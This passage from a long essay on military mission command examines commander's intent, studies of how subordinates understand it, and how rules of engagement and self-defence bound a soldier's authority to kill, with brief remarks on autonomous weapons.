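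The two systems differ more over where a subordinate's freedom comes from. In Prussia the regulations gave it to junior leaders, and superiors had no right to take it away. In ADP 6-0 the commander decides how much freedom to allow and can change the amount from one phase of an operation to the next. The manual urges commanders to allow as much as acceptable risk permits, and lists factors to weigh, including the unit's training, the level of trust, the rules of engagement and how legally and ethically ambiguous the situation is. The Centre for Army Leadership, a British Army institution, similarly describes a system in which leaders "grant followers freedom of action" within a clear intent, which implies that leaders can also withdraw it.

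Responsibility has also shifted toward the commander. In 1906 a German officer who changed an obsolete order had to take full responsibility for doing so. Under ADP 6-0, subordinates answer to their commander for how they use delegated authority, but the commander remains "solely responsible" for what those subordinates do. This protects a lieutenant who makes an honest mistake, but it also gives the commander a strong reason to keep watching him or her. ADP 6-0 tells commanders to check on subordinates even after giving them a mission order.

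### The licence to depart from an order

Short definitions of mission command tend to leave out its most demanding part. Australian doctrine's slogan "what not how" and NATO's phrase "decentralized execution" most naturally suggest that the superior sets the task and the subordinate chooses the method. Under Auftragstaktik, a subordinate could also abandon the task when it no longer served its purpose.

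The lieutenant at the bridge illustrates the difference. The task was to keep enemy armour from crossing before noon. Suppose the division gets across by 0900 and then turns round to counterattack over the same bridge, while the lieutenant's radio is still dead. Under "what not how", the lieutenant may decide which pier to mine, but it is not obvious that the lieutenant may leave the bridge intact with enemy tanks approaching, since the task was to stop them. Under the test that Sonnenberger draws from present-day German doctrine, the lieutenant asks whether the captain would still have assigned this task knowing about the counterattack. The captain probably would not have, so the lieutenant may drop the task and must look for another way to serve the captain's purpose.

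The German test requires more of a subordinate than the Australian slogan does. A soldier can choose among methods without questioning the task, but to give up the task, the soldier needs some idea of why the superior wanted it and what the superior would want instead.

The American manual, ADP 6-0, keeps the licence to depart from orders in full, although its definition of mission command does not mention it. Subordinates are to follow orders until they realise that the orders no longer suit the situation. If there is time, they should then contact the commander and recommend a new course. If they cannot get through, or would miss an opportunity by trying, they "must depart from their orders". When unsure whether to ask or act, they should act within the commander's intent and report when they can. Before acting, they must weigh the gain against the risk of disrupting the coordination of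 the wider operation. That condition addresses the trouble Steinmetz caused in 1870, but it would have helped Kluck less, because he did not know enough about the other armies to judge the risk.

The manual illustrates initiative with the American airborne landing in Sicily on the night of 9 July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered the 3,400 paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever German or Italian forces they came across, cut telephone lines and set up roadblocks, and German reports exaggerated their numbers by as much as ten times. The paratroopers had lost their assigned objectives, but they knew they were there to shield the seaborne landing, and almost any attack on the defenders served that purpose, which is true of few missions. The manual's other examples of initiative also end in success, so, like the Prussian General Staff's teaching on Königgrätz,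 they don't show how often initiative goes wrong.

In June 1999 Russian troops reached the airfield at Pristina in Kosovo ahead of NATO's peacekeepers. General Wesley Clark, the American who commanded NATO's forces in Europe, ordered Lieutenant-General Sir Mike Jackson, the British commander on the ground, to block the runways. Jackson refused, telling Clark that he would not start a third world war for him, and the British government supported Jackson. The quarrel is a poor example of mission command, though people sometimes discuss it as one. Clark was in contact with Jackson, knew that the Russians were there and had made his wishes clear in person, so Jackson could not claim to be filling a gap in his orders. He rejected the order because of what it might lead to, and he was able to maintain his refusal because he also answered to the British government. A subordinate in an alliance may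 have two sets of superiors with different intents, and AJP-01's formula of a single centralised intent assumes that they have already agreed.

### How far armies practise it

Senior American officers admit that the army's daily life does not match its doctrine. The U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* reports that General Stephen Townsend, then head of the army's Training and Doctrine Command, said many people in the army found mission command "confusing or insincere". Townsend was introducing the 2019 manual as a remedy, which gave him some reason to stress the problem, but generals do not lightly report such criticism of their own institution's philosophy. Senior leaders partly blamed mandatory training for leaving junior leaders little to decide for themselves. Student research projects at the Army War College identified bureaucracy in garrison as another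 obstacle, according to an article in War Room, the college's online journal. For example, a captain who needs several signatures to run a rifle range gets little practice in acting on intent.

NATO faces a further difficulty because its officers learn their profession in different countries. Sjøgren and Nilsson interviewed 33 of the alliance's senior leaders and found that its commanders lack some of the means that a national army can use to make mission command work. They recommend that commanders arrange exercises that reward sensible risks, use simple language, and have their staffs read and discuss the doctrine, which suggests that some staffs have not read it. Sjøgren (2025), in *Entering the war machine*, a study of one multinational headquarters, describes staff work devoted to processing, or "feeding the beast", at the expense of creative thought. Ochs (2020), in *Mission Command*,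 studies lower-level binational and multinational units and finds that national differences in understanding can harm both the behaviour of junior leaders and the mission.

Most of this evidence comes from what officers say about their own organisations, and none of these studies measured how often commanders overrode subordinates in action. Still, the evidence suggests that the shared understanding that Prussian practice relied on is hard to produce by publishing a manual. Prussian officers took years to acquire it, while a German captain under a Spanish colonel in a NATO headquarters may have had a few months to develop it.

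### When decisions should move upward

Some critics think armies should practise mission command less, or at least stop treating it as the normal way to command. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, propose "flexive command", in which the decision goes to whoever understands the situation best and can still decide in time, whether that is a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away. They distinguish awareness (knowing the current facts) from understanding (knowing why things are happening and what to do about them). Sensors and networks are making awareness easier to get at every level, but understanding is as scarce as ever, and an army that always delegates may fail to use the understanding it has.

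They argue from history that decentralised armies have not always won. The Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple depended on men keeping formation, and would have fallen apart if soldiers had made independent decisions. They also think advocates of mission command overrate speed, and remark that Custer exercised it at the Little Bighorn, where he and his immediate command died. In their scheme, high strategic stakes, complex problems and few operations favour centralised control. Poor communications, a need for quick decisions, many simultaneous operations and local detail that reports cannot capture favour decentralised control.

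ADP 6-0, the manual the army published two years later, in 2019, accepts much of this. It recommends tighter control for a river crossing or an air assault, where many units have to act in step, and looser control for a pursuit. The elder Moltke made the same adjustment in August 1870. But ADP 6-0 still starts from delegation, because no single person, however well informed, can keep up with all the decisions a battle requires, whereas Hill and Niemi would want a reason for delegating each time. Their case is strongest for a rare operation with large political consequences, such as seizing an airfield already held by Russians, and weaker for a battle in which a hundred platoons need answers at once, because even a brilliant general can't attend to them all.

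Hill and Niemi do not reject mission command when communications fail. They point out that American joint doctrine, which covers all the services, already used the term in this narrower sense, for units cut off and carrying on with their last mission orders. A jammed drone is in much the same position. The narrower sense therefore suits the case for autonomous weapons better than the army's broad philosophy does, but it covers only part of what soldiers mean by mission command.

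Working communications have usually had the opposite effect. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, fear that networks could end Auftragstaktik. When a squad leader and a four-star headquarters see the same picture, the headquarters will be tempted to direct the squad. The commander then changes from a coach who prepares a team to a chess player who moves the pieces. Intermediate headquarters lose their function, and political leaders may bypass their military advisers. Simonetti and Tripodi expect automation to speed up observation and action while people still make the decisions, but those people could be much further from the fighting.

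This worry had already come up in the interwar German argument about radio, and Vietnam bears it out. The US Army's 1962 manual had introduced the German concept of mission-type orders for units scattered across a nuclear battlefield. In Vietnam, only one or two companies of a battalion might be fighting at a time, and battalion, brigade and division commanders could fly over them in helicopters and radio instructions to the captain below. Soldiers called this the "Big Squad Leader in the Sky". Patterson notes that company commanders usually heard their superior's intentions before a fight, but mostly received exact direction on how to carry them out. In 1968 the army revised the manual to let subordinates interpret broad instructions and, if they lost contact, work out the right action from what they knew of the plan, but the practice continued. For most senior officers, being able to see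 the fight and talk to the captain seems to have outweighed anything in the manual.

Hill and Niemi expect autonomous weapons to move control up the chain of command in another way. If robots in a tactical unit coordinate with one another at machine speed, the junior leader beside them cannot follow events fast enough to intervene usefully. The decisions that still matter are then those that a higher headquarters makes before the machines go into action. On this view, when a machine replaces a lieutenant, much of the lieutenant's discretion passes to a more senior human rather than to the machine.

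Defenders of mission command reply that the technology can support delegation as well as central control. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article from the Army War College's press, argues that artificial intelligence can condense large volumes of battlefield information for every level of command while preserving the autonomy of commanders at the front. That is possible, but the software does not determine who makes the decisions, and a general with a better summary may be even more inclined to intervene.

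The more persuasive reply is that the links will not last. The army now treats its large headquarters as targets. A doctrine note presented in the U.S. military video *ADN 1-26 Evolving Command Post Employ C2 Nodes* (DVIDS) advises commanders to split big command posts into small, mobile nodes that are harder to detect and hit. Dispersed headquarters would struggle to direct distant platoons under jamming. ADP 6-0 therefore tells subordinates to practise acting on intent whenever they can, rather than wait for communications to break down. Otherwise, if commanders supervise closely until the radios fail, subordinates will have to make the hardest decisions with little experience.

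## What commander's intent contains and how well subordinates grasp it

A subordinate who loses contact has to work from what the commander conveyed beforehand. Most Western armies put the core of this in a statement of commander's intent, but officers disagree about what belongs there. In the 1990s, combat officers at two US Army schools gave contradictory answers about whether intent should have two elements or five and whether the process should be structured or informal.

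The narrowest intent statements give only the operation's purpose and end state, but armies often add more. The 2007 Canadian manual, quoted at length in *Commander's Intent Redux* (Rolls, 2025), also lists acceptable risk, criteria for success and key tasks. An article in Small Wars Journal gives the US Army's version as a broad purpose, key tasks and an end state. Since key tasks are things the force must do, both versions include part of the plan in the intent.

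The differences are easier to see in an order. Suppose a colonel commanding a battalion sends a company to another bridge, this time without explosives. The captain's task is to stop enemy vehicles from crossing between 0200 and 0600. The purpose is to let a neighbouring brigade withdraw safely along a road behind the river. The colonel's intended end state is that by 0600 the brigade is clear without having had to turn and fight, and the company is fit to fight the next day. Under the plan, two platoons cover the bridge from the near bank, a third waits in reserve, and everyone leaves by a forest track at 0600. The company's area extends a kilometre either side of the bridge. The rules of engagement allow soldiers to fire at people and vehicles they have identified as enemy forces, and forbid attacks on civilians.

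The intent here is the purpose and the end state. The task is the colonel's best guess, made the evening before, at what this company must do to achieve them, and the plan is one way of carrying out the task. The captain may adjust the plan, and may also drop the task if it stops serving the intent.

The captain has no such freedom with the rules of engagement. In *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), the Canadian defence scientists Pigeau and McCann class these rules as control, meaning the structures and procedures that regulate force and manage risk. They see command as the creative part, in which someone adapts an order to circumstances. The captain can adapt an order, but danger to the brigade does not make civilians a permitted target. Permission to fire also does not oblige the captain to fire, since an enemy truck can be a permitted target when there is no longer any reason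 to attack it.

### Klein's seven components

Gary Klein, an American psychologist who studies how people make decisions in practice, tried to find out what intent statements contain. He and his colleagues examined 35 of them from brigade and battalion exercises at the US Army's National Training Center. With help from experienced officers, they drew up a list of seven components. The table applies the list to the bridge order.

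| Klein's component | What the colonel might say |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the mission (higher-level goals) | The brigade must get away without having to fight |
| Objective (an image of the desired outcome) | At 0600 the brigade is clear and the company can still fight |
| Plan sequence | Be in position by 0130, hold until 0600, leave by the forest track |
| Rationale for the plan | The bridge is the enemy's quickest way to the brigade's road |
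| Key decisions | When to commit the reserve platoon |
| Anti-goals | I don't want the company lost over a bridge that no longer matters |
| Constraints and considerations | Civilians may be using the bridge, and your area ends a kilometre from it |

Anti-goals are outcomes that the commander does not want. A subordinate can often reach a goal in a way the commander would strongly object to, so a commander who names the worst of these outcomes in advance saves the subordinate from having to guess.

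Klein then checked which components each statement contained. According to Keith Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?*, 34 of the 35 described the desired outcome but only eight mentioned higher-level goals. Only five contained anti-goals. The plan took up more than a third of the content, although it also appears elsewhere in every order. Rolls gives the share mentioning higher-level goals as 19 percent, but eight out of 35 is 23 percent.

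The missing goals matter most, because without them a subordinate cannot judge whether the superior would still have assigned the task. Klein thought the exercise might partly explain the omission, since nobody played the division or corps whose goals the statements would have cited. Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, suggests that American commanders may have left out the wider context because subordinates with little freedom had little use for it.

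Longer intent statements were not necessarily clearer. Those that Klein collected ran from 21 words to 484. One brigade commander at the National Training Center, who took pride in his intent statements, wrote a long one that mostly assigned manoeuvres to each unit. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify a mission, he answered with some irritation that if the battalion got this one thing wrong, another force would not be able to get through. Lawrence Shattuck, an army officer and psychologist who recorded the exchange, thought this answer was arguably the better statement of intent. The battalion commander had learned from it which other unit depended on him and for what. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent Defined* gives similar advice: an intent statement should not repeat the scheme of manoeuvre, assign tasks or include phrases such as "we will attack vigorously".

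Officers elsewhere say they value purpose more highly. In surveys that Stewart compares with Klein's count, 76 Australian officers ranked the purpose of the mission third among eight components, and 103 British officers ranked it fourth. The Australians ranked anti-goals last, and the British did not think of them. Another survey asked 30 British and 30 American army officers whether the task, its purpose or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them as commanders. More than 80 percent of the British chose intent and none chose the task. Only 40 percent of the Americans chose intent, and the rest divided about evenly between task and purpose. But the surveys record what officers said they valued, whereas Klein examined what American commanders wrote, so a similar count of British orders might find just as many manoeuvres.

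Rolls, a Canadian infantry officer, proposes abolishing the separate intent paragraph. Commanders would instead state the purpose in the mission itself and in every subordinate's task, so that a company would seize a crossing "in order to" let another unit through. Rolls points out that Canadian orders had no intent paragraph as late as 1991, and that the short "intention" was the only part of his orders that Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded British forces in Burma, wrote himself. A fellow officer, Jon Cox, responded to an earlier version of Rolls's argument by saying that the real problem was poor writing and that a fixed formula would limit flexibility. Rolls's proposal would remedy the omission that Klein found. His historical argument is weaker, because nobody measured how well Slim's subordinates understood him.

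### What the commander leaves unsaid

Even a colonel who covered all seven components would leave out most of what the captain needs to know. Pigeau and McCann therefore define intent as an aim together with all its connotations. They divide it into explicit intent, which the commander says or writes, and implicit intent, which the commander leaves unsaid to save time, assuming subordinates will understand it. For example, the colonel does not tell the captain to bring the wounded along at 0600 or to keep ambulances from blocking the bridge, because any officer in that army would know to do both.

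They picture intent as an iceberg or pyramid with the explicit part at its tip. Below it are expectations that come from personal experience, then those of the military profession, and at the bottom those of the surrounding culture. In a chapter of *Command Intent* (edited by Stouffer and Farley, 2008), David Bryant and two colleagues accept the basic division but doubt the layers. They see no prior evidence that the three kinds of expectation matter in that order, and they find the kinds hard to separate because armies develop within cultures.

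Pigeau and McCann also use a drawing that helps explain the experiments described below. A large box stands for every possible solution to a military problem. A smaller box inside it holds the solutions that are legal, ethical and professionally acceptable, and the commander's intent is a still smaller region. The intent is drawn as a region rather than a point because a subordinate can usually satisfy a commander in several ways.

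A commander can explain the explicit part of intent in conversation, but subordinates learn the implicit part slowly, by training and serving with other people. Pigeau and McCann later added that subordinates need reasoning ability comparable to the commander's and a similar commitment to the mission, though they concede that complete agreement would require a unit of the commander's clones.

Even explicit intent can be lost as it passes down the chain of command. In Stouffer and Farley's volume, Bernd Horn recalls commanding a Canadian battalion after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He gave his company commanders detailed orders on the situation, the likely tasks and how to prepare for them, and felt he had removed the ambiguity. Months later he came across the version one platoon commander had passed on, which came to three lines: no idea what is happening, be prepared to move, could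 be anywhere.

Armies try to catch such losses by having subordinates explain the order back to the commander. American forces do this in two stages. Soon after receiving the order, subordinates give a confirmation brief, in which they tell the commander what they understood. Chief Executive's *I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me* (2022), by a retired American major general, says this takes each of them a few minutes, usually in front of a map or terrain model. After planning their own part, they give a backbrief, in which they explain how they mean to carry it out. According to training material from Marine Corps University, this helps commanders spot gaps in the plan and places where a subordinate's plan departs from their own.

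A colonel learns more from hearing how a captain would act on the intent than from hearing the captain repeat it. If the captain says, "Once the brigade is clear I'll pull out, whatever the time," the colonel may reply that the division also needs the bridge closed until dawn. The exchange makes part of the colonel's implicit intent explicit while there is still time to discuss it. In the early 1990s, the US Center for Army Lessons Learned warned commanders against relying on such backbriefs alone. It found that 38 percent of task forces at the army's training centres used them as their only form of rehearsal, and advised combining them with physical practice of the plan, which exposes more problems.

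### Three ways the bridge order can go wrong

Suppose the company is in place at 0200 and its radios fail soon after. A good captain's next move depends on how events depart from the order.

In one case the brigade leaves early. At 0400 a patrol finds the brigade's road empty, and a soldier from the brigade's rear guard confirms that the last vehicle has gone. The task has two hours to run, but its purpose has been achieved. The captain first considers whether anyone else is relying on the bridge to be closed, and whether the artillery expects the company to stay until 0600. If all is quiet, there is little harm in staying, and the captain may well do so. If enemy tanks attack at 0430, the captain has no good reason to lose soldiers over the bridge and pulls the company back, sending a runner to report. The captain would also let a lone enemy truck cross at 0500 unless it endangered the company's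 withdrawal. The rules of engagement still permit the soldiers to destroy it, but killing the people inside would no longer help the brigade.

In another case, several hundred refugees come onto the bridge at 0300, on foot and in cars, with enemy army trucks among them. The captain's task was to stop vehicles, which can be done without destroying them. The soldiers park two of their own trucks across the near end, leave a gap for people on foot, and fire flares to halt the column. They hold fire on the army trucks while civilians surround them. If a truck forces its way through, the captain can have the reserve platoon stop it farther along the road, away from the crowd. The brigade only needs to be left alone until 0600, so holding the trucks at the barricade for three hours would serve it as well as destroying them. If the barricade fails, the captain still may not fire into the crowd.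 The brigade may then have to fight, and the captain accepts that because the colonel's intent never included protecting it by firing on civilians.

In the last case the enemy finds a ford three kilometres upstream, outside the company's area. No vehicle has crossed the bridge, so the captain could carry out the task perfectly while enemy tanks reach the brigade. A good captain sees that the bridge mattered only as a route to the brigade's road. But the captain does not know what other units have planned at the ford. They may have mined it or ordered artillery fire on it, and they will not expect friendly soldiers there. So the captain sends a runner to the nearest neighbouring unit and moves the reserve platoon to block the track from the ford as close to the company's boundary as possible. The other two platoons stay at the bridge in case the crossing at the ford is a feint.

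The colonel's order contained none of these answers. The captain worked them out from the purpose and the end state, and from much that the colonel left unsaid about lives, civilians and neighbouring units. A weapon under the same order might be given only the task, the place and the hours. Other good captains might choose differently, for example by leaving the bridge as soon as the brigade was clear, which makes it harder to measure how well subordinates understand intent.

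### Shattuck's experiment

Shattuck, who taught at the US Military Academy at West Point, tested commanders on surprises much like these. For his doctoral research, completed in 1995, he recruited four active-duty battalions: two of armour, one of mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry squadron. He gave each battalion commander a brigade order, with maps, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The commander and his staff had a week to write the battalion's order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to him. The company commanders thought the exercise was about writing orders. Only the battalion commanders and their operations officers knew that the research was about intent.

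An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's ultimate goal. In the other, the companies had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. In both, the battalion commander's intent statement contained enough information to guide a response. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company commander to do, the company commanders said what they would do, and the battalion commanders compared the answers.

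Sixteen company commanders had two reports each, which made 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of them, or 53 percent. On closer examination, three of the 17 matched only by luck, because the company commander had misread the information but still chose the right action. In another three, the two officers had chosen substantially different actions, but the battalion commander accepted the response because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, 11 of the 32 responses matched, or 34 percent.

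The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did no better. The experiment had only 16 officers, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Commanders, however, seem to expect time together to help. Peder Beausang interviewed 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior officers who had commanded coalition operations and asked how much effort they would put into making their intent clear over a year. Most drew a graph in which effort stayed high for four to six months and then fell, apparently because they expected subordinates to understand their thinking by then. If Shattuck's result holds more widely, some of that confidence is misplaced.

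The officers who matched their commander began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They also referred to the intent statement and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed generally did not mention the intent statement. Some lacked tactical knowledge. One, for example, wanted to move his company when there was no time to do so, and the enemy would have attacked its flank. Others would not act without more information, or overlooked information they had. Some kept to their assigned mission even when events nearby on the battlefield endangered the larger aim. In a few cases the two commanders understood a doctrinal term such as "delay" differently.

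These officers had already briefed their plans back to their commanders, so the usual check, the backbrief, had not prevented the mismatches. A backbrief covers the plan, but intent matters most after the plan has failed. Shattuck therefore recommended that battalions train with situation reports of this kind. The commander and subordinate would each reason aloud on video about what the subordinate should do, then watch the recordings together.

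### Problem solving and problem bounding

Stewart objects that Shattuck measured the wrong thing. Shattuck had the battalion commanders judge whether a response matched the action they had in mind, not whether it fell within the bounds of their intent, which is a looser and arguably fairer test. In terms of Pigeau and McCann's drawing, Shattuck counted only a single point inside the region as a match.

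The three responses that commanders accepted for being along the right lines support Stewart, because the commanders may have been applying the looser test of their own accord. If those three count, the stricter total rises from 11 to 14, or 44 percent. Some of the 15 responses that the commanders rejected may also have been acceptable departures. Shattuck's figures therefore cannot show how often subordinates violated their commander's intent. Shattuck did, however, find several errors by company commanders, such as exposing the company's flank or ignoring a threat to the larger aim, that would probably count as failures on any reasonable test.

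Stewart connects the dispute to a distinction that David Alberts and Richard Hayes, American writers on command, drew between two kinds of army. In a "problem-solving" army, the commander gives substantial guidance on how to reach an objective, and a good subordinate arrives at the solution the commander would have chosen. In a "problem-bounding" army, the commander sets limits in general terms and the subordinate looks for the best solution within them. Alberts and Hayes put the US Army in the first group and the British in the second, and estimated that problem-bounding directives often contain a third as much detail as problem-solving ones.

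At the ford, a problem-solving colonel who would have sent the reserve platoon expects the captain to send it. A problem-bounding colonel would be equally content if the captain shelled the ford, provided the fire endangered no friendly troops or civilians and kept the tanks off the brigade. Stewart thinks Klein's plan-heavy statements, the survey answers and the design of Shattuck's experiment all fit the American pattern, but does not regard the case as proven or rank one approach above the other. Matching the colonel's solution has a practical advantage if they lose contact, because the colonel can guess where the reserve platoon has gone and arrange the artillery accordingly. It also discourages the captain from using a better idea that the colonel hasn't thought of.

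### Other tests, and whether training helps

Researchers have since tried methods that come closer to testing the bounds. In an international headquarters experiment that Stewart reviews in Stouffer and Farley's volume, more than 100 participants in several countries judged whether short statements about what their commander, an American major-general, wanted were true or false. They were right about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The teams that worked most closely with the commander did best, chiefly because they were better at rejecting false statements. Stewart suggests that people need implicit intent to recognise what a commander does not want, since orders concentrate on what he does want. That fits Klein's finding that anti-goals rarely appear in writing. Participants in non-English-speaking countries scored lower but were just as confident.

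In a joint American and Singaporean experiment that used a similar test, participants with a full set of command-and-control software were worse at telling true statements from false ones than participants with basic tools. Subordinates can also share an understanding that their commander does not. In an Australian exercise, three subordinate commanders responded to one scenario in nearly the same way, but their superior wanted something else.

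The wording of the intent statement seems to make some difference. *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007) describes a simulated law-enforcement task in which people ranked possible actions, and agreement was measured by how closely their rankings matched. When missions changed unexpectedly, commander and subordinates agreed more if the statement gave values for setting priorities than if it gave preferences for particular actions. In the bridge example, the colonel might say that the brigade's escape matters more than holding ground, and the company's survival more than enemy losses. That ranking still helps when the tanks appear at the ford, whereas a preference for keeping two platoons on the near bank does not. The task simulated policing rather than combat, but the result fits the reason armies adopted intent statements, since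 a commander's values usually still apply when the plan no longer does.

Talking through possible surprises beforehand may also help subordinates understand intent. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tested a folding card that guides a leader through describing a situation, changing one fact at a time, and asking subordinates what they would do and why. The 166 soldiers in the study were in 49 teams, some of them real company leadership groups and others assembled for the day. Each team discussed one tactical and one social scenario for 45 to 75 minutes. Subordinates' answers to a questionnaire matched their leader's more closely afterwards than before, and about 70 percent of participants reported learning something about the leader's intent.

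The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from answering similar questions twice, or from an hour of conversation of any kind. Orvis and colleagues also didn't test whether the soldiers made better decisions in the field or still remembered the lesson a month later. But the method needs few resources, and it gives subordinates practice in applying a known intent to an unexpected situation, which Shattuck's company commanders did badly.

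On this evidence, human subordinates are an imperfect benchmark for machines, even when they have a written statement of intent and a week to plan, and are not under fire. Researchers can measure how well subordinates grasp intent by presenting the same unexpected situation to commander and subordinate separately and comparing their answers. They could test a machine the same way, but would first have to decide whether its answer must match the commander's or only stay within the intent.

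## What a soldier may decide when authority to kill is delegated

Shattuck's company commanders had to decide where to move and whom to help, whereas a soldier aiming at a person has to decide whether to kill. Knowing the commander's intent settles only part of that decision, and the law of war and the rules of engagement settle another part in advance. They leave the soldier a good deal to judge, but much of the soldier's remaining freedom is to choose not to fire.

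### The decisions behind one shot

Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint see a car speeding towards them. Two American military lawyers, John Cherry and Michael Rizzotti, discuss this case in the Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021). Somebody has to identify what is coming, judge whether the soldiers may attack the driver, weigh the likely harm to other people, consider whether an attack would serve the checkpoint's purpose, and decide whether to fire. The soldiers may have three seconds for all of this and experience it as a single decision.

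| Decision | What law and rules of engagement fix | What the soldier judges |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the target | Soldiers must tell fighters from civilians, and mission rules often demand positive identification | Whether the car holds one man or a family |
| Judging status or hostile intent | Which forces count as hostile, and what counts as a hostile act or hostile intent | Whether this driver belongs to such a force or is about to attack |
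| Weighing harm to civilians | Expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage | Who is nearby, and what the attack would gain |
| Asking whether the attack serves the purpose | Very little where the target is an enemy soldier | What the commander wanted, and whether it still requires this attack |
| Holding fire | Nobody may attack people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight | Nearly everything else, subject to the duty to defend the unit |

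The rules define who may be attacked, and the soldier has to decide whether a particular person fits the definition. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in the US Army's handbook for its lawyers, explains that once a competent authority has declared a force hostile, American troops may attack its members on sight. The basis for attack then shifts "from conduct to status". Troops may attack anyone else only if that person commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against American forces or against people and property they protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" need not mean immediate.

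The law of war has its own test for civilians, who lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. The treaties do not define direct participation, and lawyers disagree about its scope. American manuals count acts that substantially help an enemy to fight as direct participation. Cherry and Rizzotti think soldiers could reasonably conclude that the speeding driver meets this test. They would not regard the shooting as a violation if he turned out to have been a frightened man with bad brakes, provided the soldiers' mistake was honest and reasonable. American policy requires soldiers to reach their conclusion in good faith on the information available at the time.

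Weighing harm to civilians involves even more judgment. *Ordinary Soldiers* (Prescott, Beorn and colleagues, 2016), a teaching case for officers, sets out the rule of proportionality. A commander may not attack if the expected injury to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" advantage. The rule does not specify how many civilian casualties would be excessive for destroying a bridge or a machine-gun post. A staff planning an air strike may spend hours on the question, while a private at the checkpoint may have to answer it alone.

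Rules of engagement help least with the purpose of an attack, where mission command matters most. They allowed the captain at the bridge to destroy the lone enemy truck at 0500, and his only reason to let it cross came from the colonel's purpose.

### Who may approve an attack

Mission command gives subordinates more choice of means, but commanders cannot delegate a permission they do not have. The standing rules of engagement issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff require commanders at every level to keep their own rules within those of senior commanders and within the law. A colonel may let a captain choose between an ambush, a roadblock and artillery, but cannot authorize the captain to shell a crowd of refugees.

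By default, American commanders may use any available weapon or tactic, with reasonable force, without asking first. The standing rules reserve some additional measures for the president or the secretary of defense and others for the combatant commanders who run operations in each region, and leave the rest to subordinate commanders. According to *Rules of Engagement*, the measures reserved for the higher levels generally permit something that is otherwise restricted, while those left to subordinate commanders all impose restrictions. Junior commanders can therefore tighten the rules on their own authority but not loosen them, although Just Security notes that senior officials can pass a permission down the chain. A commander who further restricts rules approved by the secretary of defense must notify the secretary.

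The level of approval required for a strike can change quickly. Under President Biden, some high-profile air strikes needed the agreement of senior White House and Pentagon officials, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes*. In early 2025 the Trump administration let senior officers approve strikes without the White House, provided the targets already had an official terrorist designation. Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) reported that military leaders felt the previous White House's involvement had slowed their response to time-sensitive targets. The change gave generals more authority but did little for a platoon leader, who still could not add a name to the target list. Approval also depends on urgency, and The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military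 raids, airstrikes* notes that US Africa Command has separate approval processes for deliberate and defensive strikes.

Political leaders can also remove rules. On 2 March 2026, at a briefing on the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement". *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) contrasts this remark with the rules' role as a formal system of control. Rules of engagement are often stricter than the law, for policy reasons or to avoid escalation, and a government may decide it no longer wants the extra restraint. But as Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) points out, the rules must always accord with the laws of war, so the legal limits remain even if the rules are removed.

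It also leaves the person on the spot more to work out. Hegseth had by then replaced the senior lawyers of the army, navy and air force and abolished teams that worked to limit harm to civilians. In a letter to him that July, Crow, Warren and other members of Congress (2026) cited the Pentagon inspector general's finding that the department no longer had the "personnel and capabilities" to meet its duties on civilian harm. A soldier with fewer rules and fewer specialists to consult has more discretion but not necessarily better judgment.

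### Self-defence

A unit under attack does not need approval to shoot back. Under the American standing rules of engagement, a unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, and no mission-specific rule can remove either. The commander may, however, limit an individual soldier's right to self-defense. Defending another country's forces requires authority from the president or the secretary of defense. Troops should try to calm the situation if there is time, but they do not have to. They may use more force than the attacker did, but no more than a decisive response requires.

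In recent wars soldiers have relied on this authority more than any other. Gaston (2017) found that most international soldiers who fired their weapons in Afghanistan did so after an ambush or a roadside bomb, or when a suspected suicide bomber sped towards a checkpoint. They typically fired under self-defence or the closely related rules on hostile acts and hostile intent. Gaston also notes that little hard law governs this area. Authority to kill without approval from above therefore often depends on a frightened soldier's judgment of someone else's intentions.

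Cherry and Rizzotti worry that self-defence has crowded out everything else soldiers know about the law. In 2007 more than 150,000 American service members in Iraq received a card that allowed them to attack people committing hostile acts or showing hostile intent, but did not mention people they could attack because of their status. A soldier trained on that card might let a gunman walk away from a firefight because he wrongly believed the law protected the gunman. Cherry and Rizzotti accept that commanders may have good reasons to order such restraint, but they object to soldiers mistaking a commander's policy for a legal limit, since the policy may change in the next war.

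### The girl with the goats

In the spring of 2004 a team of US Army Rangers climbed a mountain in Afghanistan by night to watch for Taliban fighters crossing from Pakistan. At daybreak a farmer spotted them. Then a girl of five or six came up from the village with two goats and walked a long loop around the team, glancing at them. They heard a chirping sound and thought she was whistling to the goats. They later realised she had been reporting their position by radio. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left, and the gunfire brought out the whole village, so the team had to call for extraction.

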